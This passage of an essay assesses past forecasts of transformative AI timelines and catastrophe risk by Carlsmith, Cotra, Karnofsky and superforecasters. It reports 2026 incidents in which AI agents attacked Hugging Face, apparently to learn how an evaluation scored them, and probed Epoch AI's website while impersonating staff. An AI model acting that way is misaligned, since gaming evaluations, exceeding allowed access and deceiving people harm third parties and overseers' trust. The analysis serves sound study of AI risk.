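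He was also writing almost a year before METR's assessment. Faster AI research at one company is a reason to move the date earlier, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the wider economy could grow. A median of about 2050 for growth of that size is defensible, though the recent evidence supports an earlier date. Karnofsky's 2060 is harder to defend because he used a looser definition, under which AI could qualify through its scientific abilities before it visibly affected growth.

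The medians were probably too late, but nobody can be sure yet. If progress stalls and transformative AI still has not arrived by 2045, the 2020 forecasts will look more accurate than the 2025 ones.

### Why nobody can score the risk estimates

Carlsmith's estimate covers the period to 2070, and the catastrophe it describes has not happened. Cotra's and Karnofsky's 2022 estimates assume a technology that does not clearly exist yet.

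Even the outcome by 2070 may provide little evidence about which risk estimate was better. A catastrophe would favor Carlsmith's original 5% over the superforecasters' 1% by 2.3 bits on a logarithmic score, but it might leave no one alive to compare them. If there is no catastrophe, the 1% will score better by only 0.06 bits.

For now, people can only check the earlier steps in the argument. One is that AI agents will do serious things their developers did not intend, and the incidents of 2026 bear on it. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. This resembles Cotra's prediction that training would favour models that pursue high ratings instead of the task. In October, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, though they got no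 private data.

In 2021, arguments about unauthorised behaviour of this kind were mostly about future systems. Now it has happened at companies with strong reasons to prevent it, which makes Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment more plausible. However, evaluators design tests to provoke bad behaviour, so a few incidents during tests can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The agents also caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and there is no public evidence that they were trying to gain lasting power.

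The incidents do little to settle the main disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters over whether people would contain the damage. People contained it in 2026, but the systems were still much weaker than the ones Carlsmith worried about.

Companies have also responded to these warnings, as Carlsmith expected. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, growing faster after the Hugging Face attack. This increase makes Cotra's assumption of no specific countermeasures less realistic, but it doesn't show that AI systems have become safer.

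METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. Carlsmith and the superforecasters could both accept that assessment, because it covered those models, while the two sides disagreed about systems that could outperform people at research, strategy and persuasion.
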